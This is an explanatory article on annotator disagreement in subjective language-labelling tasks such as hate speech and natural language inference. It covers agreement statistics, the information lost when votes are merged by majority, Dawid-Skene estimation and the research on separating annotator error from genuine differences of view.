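# Annotator Disagreement in Subjective Language Tasks and What a Single Label per Item Loses

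## How texts get their labels and why annotators disagree

Data annotation means labeling raw material, such as social media posts or chatbot replies, so that developers can use the labels to train or test a machine-learning model. The people who do this work are called annotators. Most datasets end up with one label per text, called the gold label, which developers treat as the correct answer.

How reasonable that is depends on the question. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four animal pictures. Annotators will usually all agree on whether each animal is a cat or a dog, but they start to differ on whether the same animals are calm, neutral or playful. Labelling hate speech, emotions, values or preferences mostly resembles the second question. These tasks are subjective, meaning that careful, competent people can reach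 different answers.

Suppose someone comments under a local news story: "They move in, and a year later you can't recognise the street." Three annotators must label the comment hateful or not hateful. The first takes "they" to mean immigrants and labels it hateful. The second also thinks of immigrants, but doesn't consider grumbling about change hateful, and labels it not hateful. The third assumes the writer is complaining about wealthy newcomers and labels it not hateful.

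### From comment to gold label

Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) list the usual steps in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*. A team selects texts, defines the phenomenon it is studying, writes a labelling scheme with guidelines, has several people annotate, measures how far they agree, and merges their answers. For the comment about the street, the annotators would probably be crowd workers, paid a small fee per item on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They vote two to one for "not hateful", so the team uses that label and discards the dissenting vote. If the comment is in the training data, the model gets a hard label, a target with all its weight on "not hateful". If it is in the test data, a model that answers "hateful" is marked wrong, although one of the three annotators gave that answer.

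In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) recommend annotating in small batches, checking each batch, and retraining the annotators or repairing the guidelines if needed before continuing. They also examined 591 publications that introduce text datasets, 314 of which report human annotation or validation, and found that few mention pilot studies or repeated rounds. To combine several votes into one label, most teams took the majority vote. Only three datasets reportedly used probabilistic aggregation, which infers the label using estimates of each annotator's reliability.

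Texts also usually get few votes. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse. Seven have about three or fewer labels per entry, and two have five. One had 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts.

The first label increasingly comes from a machine. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, describes a shift from people producing labels to people checking a model's suggestions. Workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of contradicting it. Some also give the answer they think the requester wants, because an unusual answer can cost them money. The review is a thematic reading of the literature, so it is better evidence that these pressures exist than of how common they are. The pressures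 are still a reason to be wary of very high agreement.

### Two ways to end up with one label

"One label per item" covers two different practices. In single annotation, only one person labels each text. In majority labeling, several people label it, and the votes that differ from the majority are discarded. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) treats both as ways of losing disagreement, either because there are too few annotators to cover the range of opinion or because merging their labels enforces a consensus. Single annotation was long the norm. Aroyo and Welty (2015) write in *Truth Is a Lie* that often more than 90 percent of examples are seen by only one annotator, with a small overlap left for measuring agreement.

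The two practices lose different information. Under single annotation, the label on the comment about the street depends on which of the three people happened to open it. Over many such comments, the minority reading appears in the labels about as often as annotators hold it, but nothing marks the comments as contested, and later analysis cannot recover opinions that nobody collected. With a majority label, the team knows that the annotators split two to one, at least until it deletes the votes. But a majority label matches the more common reading more often than a single vote would, and almost always does when there are many votes. A view held by a third of annotators can therefore nearly disappear from the labels.

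Publishing the separate votes alongside majority labels is an easy partial remedy for what those labels lose. Frenda and colleagues call for this, as does Plank (2022) in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Single annotation has no such remedy, because each text has only one vote. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) also point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how much one person may label, so a dataset can mostly reflect its busiest annotators. Single annotation is more exposed to this problem because no other annotators can outvote them.

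A majority label does not necessarily represent the people who voted. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile's *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* describes a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. No radiologist matched the majority diagnosis in more than 89 percent of cases. In an emotion-recognition study, raters matched the majority label less than half the time on average.

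### Measuring agreement

Teams usually judge their labels by how far the annotators agree. The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items on which two annotators choose the same label. Its weakness is that people also agree by luck, especially when one label is rare. Suppose annotators A and B both label the same 100 comments:

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
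| **A: hateful** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A: not hateful** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 comments, so observed agreement is 0.80. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement they would reach if each kept to the same rate of "hateful" but handed out the labels at random. Both would then choose "hateful" on 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the comments and "not hateful" on 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

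κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If A and B had each marked half the comments hateful and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of annotators, copes with missing labels, and can treat a near miss on a rating scale as less serious than a distant one. Its definition runs through disagreement:

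α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all the annotators' pooled labels differ. In the table, 40 of the 200 labels are "hateful", so that chance is 2 × 40 × 160 / (200 × 199), or about 0.322. The observed disagreement is 0.20, so alpha is about 0.38.

On a popular scale, kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" and those from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", but the scale's inventors based it on personal opinion. Social scientists often want an alpha of at least 0.80. Subjective datasets tend to fall well short of this level. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.27 for the emotion dataset GoEmotions and 0.46 for the hate speech dataset HateXplain. Such numbers are hard to interpret. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio favour alpha-like coefficients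 for many language tasks but concede that their values are even harder to interpret. Klie and colleagues found that dataset papers frequently report agreement without interpreting it.

The table alone can't show why A's and B's labels differ. Suppose they have the same opinion of every comment and consider about 11 of the 100 hateful, but each clicks the wrong button at random about 11 percent of the time. The expected result is the table above. The same table and kappa could also arise if neither made mistakes but they firmly disagreed about 20 comments, if they filled gaps in the guidelines differently, or if some comments had two natural readings. Telling these causes apart requires more evidence, such as asking the same people to label the comments again or to give their reasons.

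GoEmotions illustrates the difficulty. Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30 percent of its labels are wrong, so its kappa of 0.27 may reflect labeling errors as well as differences in how people read emotion.

High agreement can also mislead. The two annotators who marked the comment about the street "not hateful" agreed on the label but disagreed about what the comment meant. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make the general point in *Data Annotation as Measurement* by distinguishing reliability, whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, whether it is correct. Agreement is some evidence of reliability but weak evidence of validity, because annotators can all misread a concept in the same way.

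### Text, task and annotator

Most proposed lists of reasons for annotator disagreement reduce to three sources. Aroyo and Welty start from the triangle of reference, a diagram from the theory of meaning that connects a sign, the thing it refers to and the person who interprets it. In annotation, these become the text, the available labels and the annotator. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, divides the sources in much the same way, into data, task and annotator.

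Annotators may disagree because the text leaves out information they need. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that its targets have adopted for themselves, where the right label depends on who is writing. The task may also be vague. The same paper cites sentences that begin "Berlin decided", where annotators without instructions on the point could reasonably label Berlin a place or an organisation. Even when a question is clear, its framing can affect the answers. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibits.

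Finally, annotators bring their own values, experience and language. Fleisig and colleagues also cite a study of Venezuelan image labellers whose apparent errors arose because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. They warn against confusing statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but may know more about the text than the other annotators, in which case the average is the prejudiced judgement.

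A single vote often involves all three sources. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) defines ambiguity as an interaction between an item and the guidelines, a corner case where even an expert would not know what to do. According to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), people have to infer missing context and may do so differently. The comment about the street, for example, does not identify "they", the guidelines may not cover unnamed groups, and each annotator fills the gap from experience.

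Separating the causes of disagreement is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity) and argue that problems that look alike in the finished labels need changes at different points in the annotation process. For example, retraining helps a confused worker but not two people who understand the task perfectly and disagree about what counts as hate.

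*ToxiREX* (2026) describes a dataset of toxic comments whose annotators reviewed their own disagreements and sorted them into errors, compatible answers that were both right, and subjective differences. Depending on the question, they had originally given identical answers on 34 to 82 percent of comments. After they corrected the errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 percent of comments for every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. The sorting relies on annotators' accounts of their own choices, and some may have preferred to call an error a subjective difference.

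### From noise to perspective

Fleisig and colleagues describe an older view in which annotators are imperfect at identifying a single underlying truth, and merging their labels cancels out their errors. Aroyo and Welty criticized this view in 2015 by listing seven "myths" of human annotation, including that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that one annotator is enough.

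Their evidence came mostly from medical sentences. One was about gadolinium agents and a disease seen in patients with kidney failure. Some annotators thought it expressed a cause and others a side effect, and both readings look sound. They also argued that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without raising quality. Annotators using one set had to assume that geographic relations are static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere "to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital.

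Aroyo and Welty's examples show that some items have several defensible labels and that the spread of votes helps to find them. The examples don't support their further claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Annotators agreed unanimously that another of their sentences, on antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus, expresses treatment.

Later work developed this criticism into a programme that Basile, Cabitza and Campagner named perspectivism, which holds that datasets and models should preserve annotators' differing judgements. In its weak form, researchers collect many opinions but may still reduce them to one label, even by majority vote. Much ordinary crowdsourcing already fits that definition. The strong form departs from this practice by keeping the separate labels through training and testing.

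Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for differences between annotators' labels that reflect plausible readings rather than slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Applying the term requires telling plausible readings from slips, which Plank lists as an open challenge.

### One rule or many judgements

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation by what the dataset is for. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one rule set out in the guidelines, which is what a platform needs to enforce its content policy. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, in which everyone reports their own judgement, much as in a survey. Röttger and colleagues think neither kind is better in general, but they object that most dataset creators choose neither, so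 their datasets don't capture a range of beliefs or apply one consistently.

They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts from an existing hate speech dataset. The three original annotators had split two to one on every post. They randomly assigned 60 new annotators, all in the UK, to three groups of 20. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

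| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The posts were the same and chance decided who joined which group, so the jump to 0.78 comes from the task. The third group matters most for ordinary practice. A request for objective criteria plus a brief definition, which is about what many hate speech datasets offer, produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. (The kappas themselves are not typical values for hate speech, since the team deliberately chose posts that had already divided people.)

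The second group was instructed to disregard their own feelings. Someone who found a post hateful but saw that it failed the criteria would mark it "not hateful" without changing their mind. Detailed guidelines settle which label to record but don't resolve the difference of opinion, so it would be wrong to conclude that the original two-to-one splits were errors.

The choice also changes how to interpret an agreement score. Under a prescriptive design, a low kappa means something needs fixing, because either the annotators misapplied the rule or the rule has gaps. Under a descriptive design, kappa measures at best how subjective the task is and can't be used to judge the quality of the work. Prescriptive datasets would be easier to check if annotators noted which rule they applied, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. Usually they don't, so nobody can tell afterwards whether two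 annotators used different rules or read the same rule differently.

### When a single label is a reasonable aim

People almost always agree on some questions. Plank's examples include whether "learn" is a verb and whether an image contains a bird. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) sorts tasks on a scale from observable to abstract. At the observable end, a dissenting answer is probably wrong, and the team should resolve the disagreement. At the abstract end, no scheme can define the concept completely without departing from how people use it, so the team should expect valid disagreement.

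The boundary is less clear than the scale suggests. Fleisig and colleagues report a study of image classification in which annotators disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Subjective tasks, in turn, can still have wrong answers. Klie and colleagues observe that it is often much easier to recognize a wrong label than to name the one right label. An annotator who reads the comment about the street as praise for the local council has made a mistake, regardless of how the other three annotators read it.

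A single label is also reasonable on a very subjective task if someone has openly chosen the rule. A moderator has to remove the comment or leave it up, and a written policy lets users see and contest the standard behind the decision. But somebody has to decide whose standard to use, and Röttger and colleagues note that this choice can disregard minority beliefs if the people who hold them have no part in writing the guidelines.

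## What the statistics say is lost when votes become one label

Suppose that 70 percent of the people who might annotate a comment would call it offensive. Three of them, picked at random, vote on it. "Offensive" wins if all three choose it or if exactly two do:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If 70% of people find a comment offensive, the chance that most annotators in a randomly chosen group will vote "offensive" is 0.784 with three annotators and 0.901 with nine. Suppose a training set contains thousands of such comments that look alike to the model. A model that fits the majority labels will put the probability of "offensive" at 0.784 or 0.901, depending on how many annotators the team hired, even though the share of people who find the comments offensive is 0.70 in both cases.

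Majority voting exaggerates the more common opinion. A comment that 30 percent of people would call offensive gets that label 21.6 percent of the time when three annotators vote and 9.9 percent of the time when nine do. A comment that more people find offensive is still more likely to get the label. The exaggeration doesn't matter to a moderator who only needs to know what most people think, but it misleads one who wants to remove only the comments that at least 70 percent of users object to.

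Small groups are even less likely to determine the label. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the annotator pool and, on certain comments, always gives the opposite answer to everyone else. Three randomly chosen annotators include at least one member of the group with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. The group's answer becomes the majority label only if at least two of the three belong to the group, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent.

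| Annotators per comment | "Offensive" wins when 70% of people would choose it | The 10% group has at least one vote | The 10% group's answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 41.0% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 61.3% | 0.09% |

Assigning more annotators to each comment makes it more likely that a member of the group votes on it, but less likely that the label reflects the group's answer. With nine annotators, a member votes on about six in ten comments, but the group's answer becomes the label on fewer than one in a thousand.

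### Why one random vote is right on average

With a single annotator, both proportions in the table match the population. This carries over to training because of the form of cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise. If a model gives "offensive" the probability q, and the label y is 1 for "offensive" and 0 otherwise, then

loss = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q)

Cross-entropy loss is linear in the label because the label only multiplies the log terms. Averaging the losses on several votes thus gives the same number as computing one loss on the average vote. For two "offensive" votes and one "not offensive", both equal −⅔ log q − ⅓ log(1 − q), where q is the model's predicted probability of "offensive". *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) uses the same identity for knowledge distillation, where one model learns from another model's predicted probabilities.

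Let p be the share of people who would call the comment offensive. A random vote is 1 with probability p, so a model that predicts q has an expected loss of −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This equals the loss on the soft label p and is lowest when q = p. If p is 0.70, a majority label from three annotators is 1 with probability 0.784, so the model's best prediction becomes 0.784. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports a parallel result: the best source of training probabilities is the classifier whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which is not necessarily the most accurate classifier. Majority labels match the more common answer more reliably than single votes do, but they are a worse guide to the proportion.

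Training on a single vote per comment adds variance to the loss. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a comment offensive and the model predicts 0.70. Its loss is 0.36 if the sampled annotator says "offensive" and 1.20 otherwise, for an average of 0.61. With the soft label, the loss is always 0.61. By the law of total variance, the variance of the loss across a dataset comes partly from real differences between comments and partly from which annotators happened to answer. True vote shares remove the second part, and an average of m independent votes cuts it to 1/m of its size. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) credits this observation to a 2021 analysis by Menon and colleagues. In practice, a model trained on single votes needs more comments to reach the same precision.

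The argument holds only if the vote is a random draw from the people whose opinions matter and the model averages over many similar comments. A large network that passes through a small dataset many times can memorise each comment's one vote and learn 0 or 1 instead of 0.70. The algebra only describes the target, so training experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

### What single annotation still loses

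Single votes can be right on average, but a team can't use them to measure agreement on any one comment or to tell error from opinion. Suppose each comment in a set of similar comments gets one vote, and 30 percent are labeled "offensive". It could be that 30 percent of people find them offensive and no annotator made a mistake, that 20 percent do and annotators click the wrong button one time in six, or that nobody does and annotators are wrong 30 percent of the time. The expected labels are the same in all three cases, so collecting more comments this way wouldn't show which is true.

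More votes per item help with part of this. In the simplest case, each item has one correct class out of two, and each annotator has a fixed error rate for each class. With one annotator, there are three unknowns (how common the first class is and the two error rates), but the data provide only one number. With two annotators, there are five unknowns and three numbers. With three, there are seven of each, so a solution becomes possible. *InstanT* (2023) states a general version as a theorem: three labels per item are necessary and sufficient to recover the error rates, as long as the labels are "informative". For two classes, this means that an annotator's answers depend on the true class. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops that assumption and reaches a less optimistic result.

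Both theorems assume that each item has a correct label that annotators can get wrong, so on a subjective question even three votes aren't enough to tell whether an annotator misread the item or holds a different view.

The third loss comes from how teams assign comments to annotators. Xu and Jurgens cite several studies in which individual annotators had stable biases. For example, one annotator might mark 150 of 1,000 comments about immigration as hateful, while a stricter one marks 350 of 1,000 comments about religion. A model trained on these labels will learn that religion as a topic is evidence of hate, even if the two batches are equally hateful. Having the same two people label more comments does not average this out.

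Shuffling the comments before assigning them would fix the problem without extra labels, because each annotator's threshold would then affect every topic equally. But a team that forgot to shuffle can't discover the mistake from single labels, and would need some comments that both annotators had labeled.

### Fitting every vote or only the winner

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out what happens to a trained model when a team throws away the votes and keeps the winner. In their basic setting, each item is a list of numerical features, x. A set of true weights, θ*, combines the features into a score s, and each of m annotators independently answers "yes" with probability

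1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 means an even split, 0.85 means that 70 percent say yes, and 2.2 means 90 percent. The task is to recover θ* from n items. Cheng and colleagues compare two estimators, both forms of logistic regression, with "yes" coded as +1 and "no" as −1:

- All votes: choose θ to minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩)) over all n × m votes.
- Majority labels: choose θ to minimise the average of the same loss over the n winning labels.

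Here ⟨θ, x⟩ is the score that the fitted weights give the item. The direction of the weights determines where the boundary between "yes" and "no" lies, and their scale determines how quickly the predicted probability moves away from one half as an item gets further from that boundary. A model with the right direction and too large a scale puts items on the correct side but is overconfident, and therefore poorly calibrated.

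When the features follow a normal distribution and n is large, both estimators find the right direction. The all-votes estimator also finds the right scale, while the majority estimator overestimates it by a factor that grows with the square root of m.

The square root comes from the behaviour of averages. Near the boundary, about ½ + s/4 of people say yes to an item with score s. The share of yes votes in a sample of m people scatters around that figure by about 1/(2√m). Which side wins depends on the lean relative to the scatter:

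(s/4) ÷ (1/(2√m)) = s√m / 2

Taking the majority label of m annotators therefore has roughly the same effect as multiplying an item's score s by √m, and the fitted curve has to be that much steeper to match. A comment that 70 percent of people find offensive, for example, has a true score of 0.85. The probability that the majority labels it offensive is 0.784 with three annotators and 0.901 with nine, which correspond to scores of 1.29 and 2.21. These are 1.5 and 2.6 times the true score, a little below √3 and √9, because the theorem fixes the rate of growth only up to a constant.

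Someone can shrink the scores back afterwards only if they know how the team made the labels. Cheng and colleagues prove that majority labels alone are compatible with any scale if the number of annotators and the shape of their response curve are unknown. For example, if 78.4 percent of similar comments have the majority label "offensive", the team may have asked one person per comment from a population in which 78.4 percent object, three from one in which 70 percent do, or nine from one in which about 62.5 percent do. A dataset with majority labels but no vote counts should at least state how many people voted on each item.

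Majority labels also make the estimate less precise. With m annotators per item, the variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to 1/m when all votes are used, but only 1/√m with majority labels. Constants aside, nine annotators cut the variance to a ninth with all votes and to a third with majority labels. Only items near an even split carry much information about where the boundary lies, and majority voting makes most of those look settled. The loss is small when nearly every item is close to a coin flip, because the majority could still go either way. It is large on easy data, where voting can produce labels that a straight boundary separates perfectly, which makes logistic regression unstable.

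All of this assumes that the model has the right response curve. Suppose annotators make mistakes so often that only 90 percent say yes to even the clearest case. The logistic curve cannot represent that limit, so the all-votes estimator fits the wrong shape to every vote, and the resulting error does not shrink as the number of annotators per item, m, grows. The majority estimator keeps improving at its slower rate of 1/√m, because the majority of a large group of people who are each right 90 percent of the time is almost always right, whatever the exact curve. This is a serious argument for majority labels when a team has many annotators, a poor idea of how they make mistakes, and no need for calibrated probabilities. The team could also estimate the response curve or each annotator's reliability first and then fit all the votes, which restores the faster rate if those estimates are good.

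The robustness covers only some kinds of error, because the theory assumes that all annotators share the same θ*. They may differ in reliability, but on each item they all lean to the same side. The model excludes groups that consistently lean the other way, like the 10 percent in the earlier example, so the theorem doesn't show that outvoting them is harmless.

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on images. In one dataset, 39 people had labelled each of 108 photographs as one of two similar blue birds. Models fitted to all the votes had lower classification error and better calibration than models fitted to majority labels. A second dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. On the full set the two methods hardly differed, which makes sense because more than 80 percent of the pictures had unanimous labels, and keeping all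 the votes can only help where annotators disagreed. On the 441 pictures where at most 90 percent of annotators agreed, fitting to all the votes again did better.

### Dawid and Skene's hidden truth

Majority voting gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. The classic alternative comes from medicine, where clinicians may record different findings for the same patient and nobody knows the right answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing that answer. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, from the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, compares annotators in this model to diagnostic tests, each with its own rates of false alarms and missed cases.

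The model has three ingredients. Each item has one true category, which nobody observes. Each category has a prevalence, meaning the share of items that belong to it. And each annotator has a response table, which gives the probability of every answer for every true category. The model supposes that an item first gets its true category according to the prevalences, and that each annotator then answers independently according to their table. Estimation goes round in a loop:

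1. Guess the true categories, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate the prevalences and every annotator's response table from them.
3. For each item and each possible category, multiply the prevalence of the category by the probability that each annotator would have given their actual answer if that category were true. Rescale the products so that they add up to 1. These are the new guesses, now in the form of probabilities.
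4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which step 3 overrules the majority. Category 1 has a prevalence of 0.2 and category 2 a prevalence of 0.8. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. With the response tables in the example, the products are:

- Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
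- Category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

After rescaling, category 1 has a probability of only 0.11, even though two of the three annotators chose it. The probability is low because those two often label category 2 items as category 1, the third annotator is more reliable, and category 2 is four times as common as category 1.

The model improves on majority voting when each item has a correct label. An annotator who answers without reading has the same response probabilities whatever the true category, so their votes don't affect the estimated label. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to word meanings, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. They obtained confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, at less than half the cost of conventional annotation. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends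 the method over majority voting when annotators make different kinds of error.

Assuming that each item has one hidden true label causes problems on a subjective task. Suppose five annotators label the same 100 comments, each applying their own standard for hate without error. Four share one standard, and the fifth has a broader one. All five call 20 comments hateful and 60 not hateful. Only the fifth calls the other 20 hateful.

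The majority vote in step 1 gives 20 hateful comments and 80 that are not. In step 2, the four annotators get perfect response tables. The fifth gets a false-alarm rate of 25 percent, because they called 20 of the 80 "not hateful" comments hateful. Step 3 then gives, for each contested comment:

- Hateful: 0.2 × 0⁴ × 1 = 0
- Not hateful: 0.8 × 1⁴ × 0.25 = 0.2

The probability of "not hateful" is therefore 1, and another round changes nothing. The result is complete certainty about 20 comments on which a fifth of the annotators disagreed, and an accuracy estimate of 80 percent for a perfectly consistent person. A team that drops its least accurate annotators would drop this person first. Practical versions of the method add small amounts to the counts to avoid exact zeros, so the probability is slightly below 1.

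Passonneau and Carpenter point out that an annotator with a strong bias can be inaccurate and still informative. When the fifth annotator votes "not hateful", the comment almost certainly isn't hateful by the others' standard either. But this uses the minority's votes only to help predict the majority's answer.

A related model called GLAD gives each item a difficulty and each annotator an ability. A contested comment can then count as hard to label, but adding difficulty doesn't remove the assumption that each item has one true label.

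Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated the problem on a larger scale, with 150 annotators split 80 to 20 between two groups and 500 items with five labels each. As they raised the share of items on which the groups held opposite views, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three related models still recovered the majority's labels accurately but grew less and less accurate on the minority's. This is almost inevitable because a method that returns one label per item can't match two opposite ones.

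In a simulation, Ivey and colleagues set each annotator's true competence and compared it with the estimate from MACE, a widely used descendant of Dawid and Skene's model. The correlation was 0.58. It was 0.81 for their own model, which allows each group its own correct answer. These correlations didn't differ significantly between majority and minority members, so misreading disagreement as error made the competence estimates less accurate for both. However, the simulation favors the group-based model because members of a group always agreed unless they were careless, and real groups agree less consistently.

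### When merging the votes helps

In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) ask when it is better to merge an item's votes before training and when it is better to train on each vote separately. The second approach averages the loss over the item's votes, which for cross-entropy is the same as using a soft label. Like Dawid and Skene, they assume that each item has a correct class. They call the rate at which annotators depart from that class noise, so on a subjective task every dissenting opinion counts as noise.

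Merging makes labels cleaner, by an amount that depends on how noisy they were. If each annotator is wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4 percent of the time and a majority of nine about 2 percent. If each is wrong 40 percent of the time, the figures are 35.2 and 27 percent. Keeping the votes separate leaves the noise in but gives the model more data per item. Wei and colleagues derive worst-case limits on the error of each method, and the limit for separate votes is lower only if

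(noise removed by merging) ÷ (1 − 1/√η) ≤ √(log(1/δ) / 2N)

N is the number of items, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and η measures how much extra data the separate votes are worth, with 1 meaning none. The right-hand side shrinks as N grows, so larger datasets favour merging. High noise favours separate votes if annotators are few, because a majority vote among so few people removes little of the noise.

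Wei and colleagues conclude that separate votes are better when noise is high or annotators are few, and that merged labels are better when noise is low or annotators are many. Their inequality supports the claim about few annotators less well than they suggest. In their formula, η exceeds 1 only with about 27 or more annotators per item. With three or nine annotators, η equals 1, the left-hand side becomes infinite, and merging has the lower of the two limits. The advice to keep votes separate when annotators are few therefore rests mainly on experiments.

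Those experiments had mixed results. Keeping votes separate consistently worked better on two small datasets with artificial noise, one with six classes and the other with ten. Merging tended to work better on two datasets with only two classes, which matters for hate speech because its labels are often just yes or no. The table gives some of the test accuracies for models trained with cross-entropy. CIFAR-10N is another set of human labels for small pictures, and German is one of the two-class datasets.

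| Dataset | Noise | Annotators per item | Separate votes | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | about 18% | 3 | 89.77% | 89.52% |
| CIFAR-10H | under 10% | 49 | 80.81% | 81.66% |
| German | 20% (artificial) | 3 | 70.00% | 69.00% |
| German | 20% (artificial) | 49 | 69.25% | 73.00% |

The advantage of separate votes over majority labels on CIFAR-10N is too small to count as evidence. A significance test gave a p-value of 0.71, so a gap of that size would often arise by chance. Wei and colleagues misread the high value as confirming a difference. On CIFAR-10H, merging the votes has a statistically clear advantage.

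Unlike Wei and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that keeping all votes was better on the same dataset, but the two teams scored predictions differently. Cheng and colleagues used the 441 pictures that had divided people and scored each prediction by how many annotators disagreed with it. Wei and colleagues did not restrict their comparison to contested pictures, and they measured accuracy against one correct class per picture. Merging the votes helped to name the object, while keeping them helped to predict what people would answer. Predicting people's answers is closer to the purpose of a dataset of opinions about offensiveness.

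## Separating annotator error from real differences of view

Some dissenting votes are errors and others are real differences of view, but a dataset with one vote per annotator per item doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart. Dawid and Skene's method treats them all as errors, and a soft label treats them all as opinions. A few research teams have collected more information, mostly on natural language inference (NLI), where annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Their methods also apply to hate speech, but their error rates may not, because judging hate speech involves more personal opinion.

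### Many votes on one item

If people disagree about an item only because of random error, their ratings should scatter around a single value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on sentence pairs from five NLI datasets. They asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. After excluding some workers and unusable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They held back ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. If the extra curves only captured chance clumps, they wouldn't help predict the ten held-back ratings.

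The extra curves generally helped where the second model used them. About 20 percent of the pairs had a substantial second cluster of ratings. On one such pair, people disagreed over whether swatting has to be forceful. Most pairs had only one cluster, so a single value with some scatter describes them well enough.

The clusters may arise because people fill in missing context differently. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia, swapped one word for a related one, and showed annotators either the two words alone, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph. Disagreement rose with context, with the variance of the ratings going from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The extra effort of reading longer texts could explain the higher variance, but effort alone shouldn't split ratings into clusters, and the multi-curve model's advantage was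 also larger for sentences and paragraphs than for words. This preliminary result suggests that more context won't reliably settle disagreements.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 votes on each of 3,113 sentence pairs from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had picked the majority label. They wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement to check the quality of the work. They tested workers instead on pairs that almost everyone answers the same way. About 40 percent of applicants failed an entry test of five such pairs. Later, one pair in ten was a hidden check, and anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75 percent had to stop.

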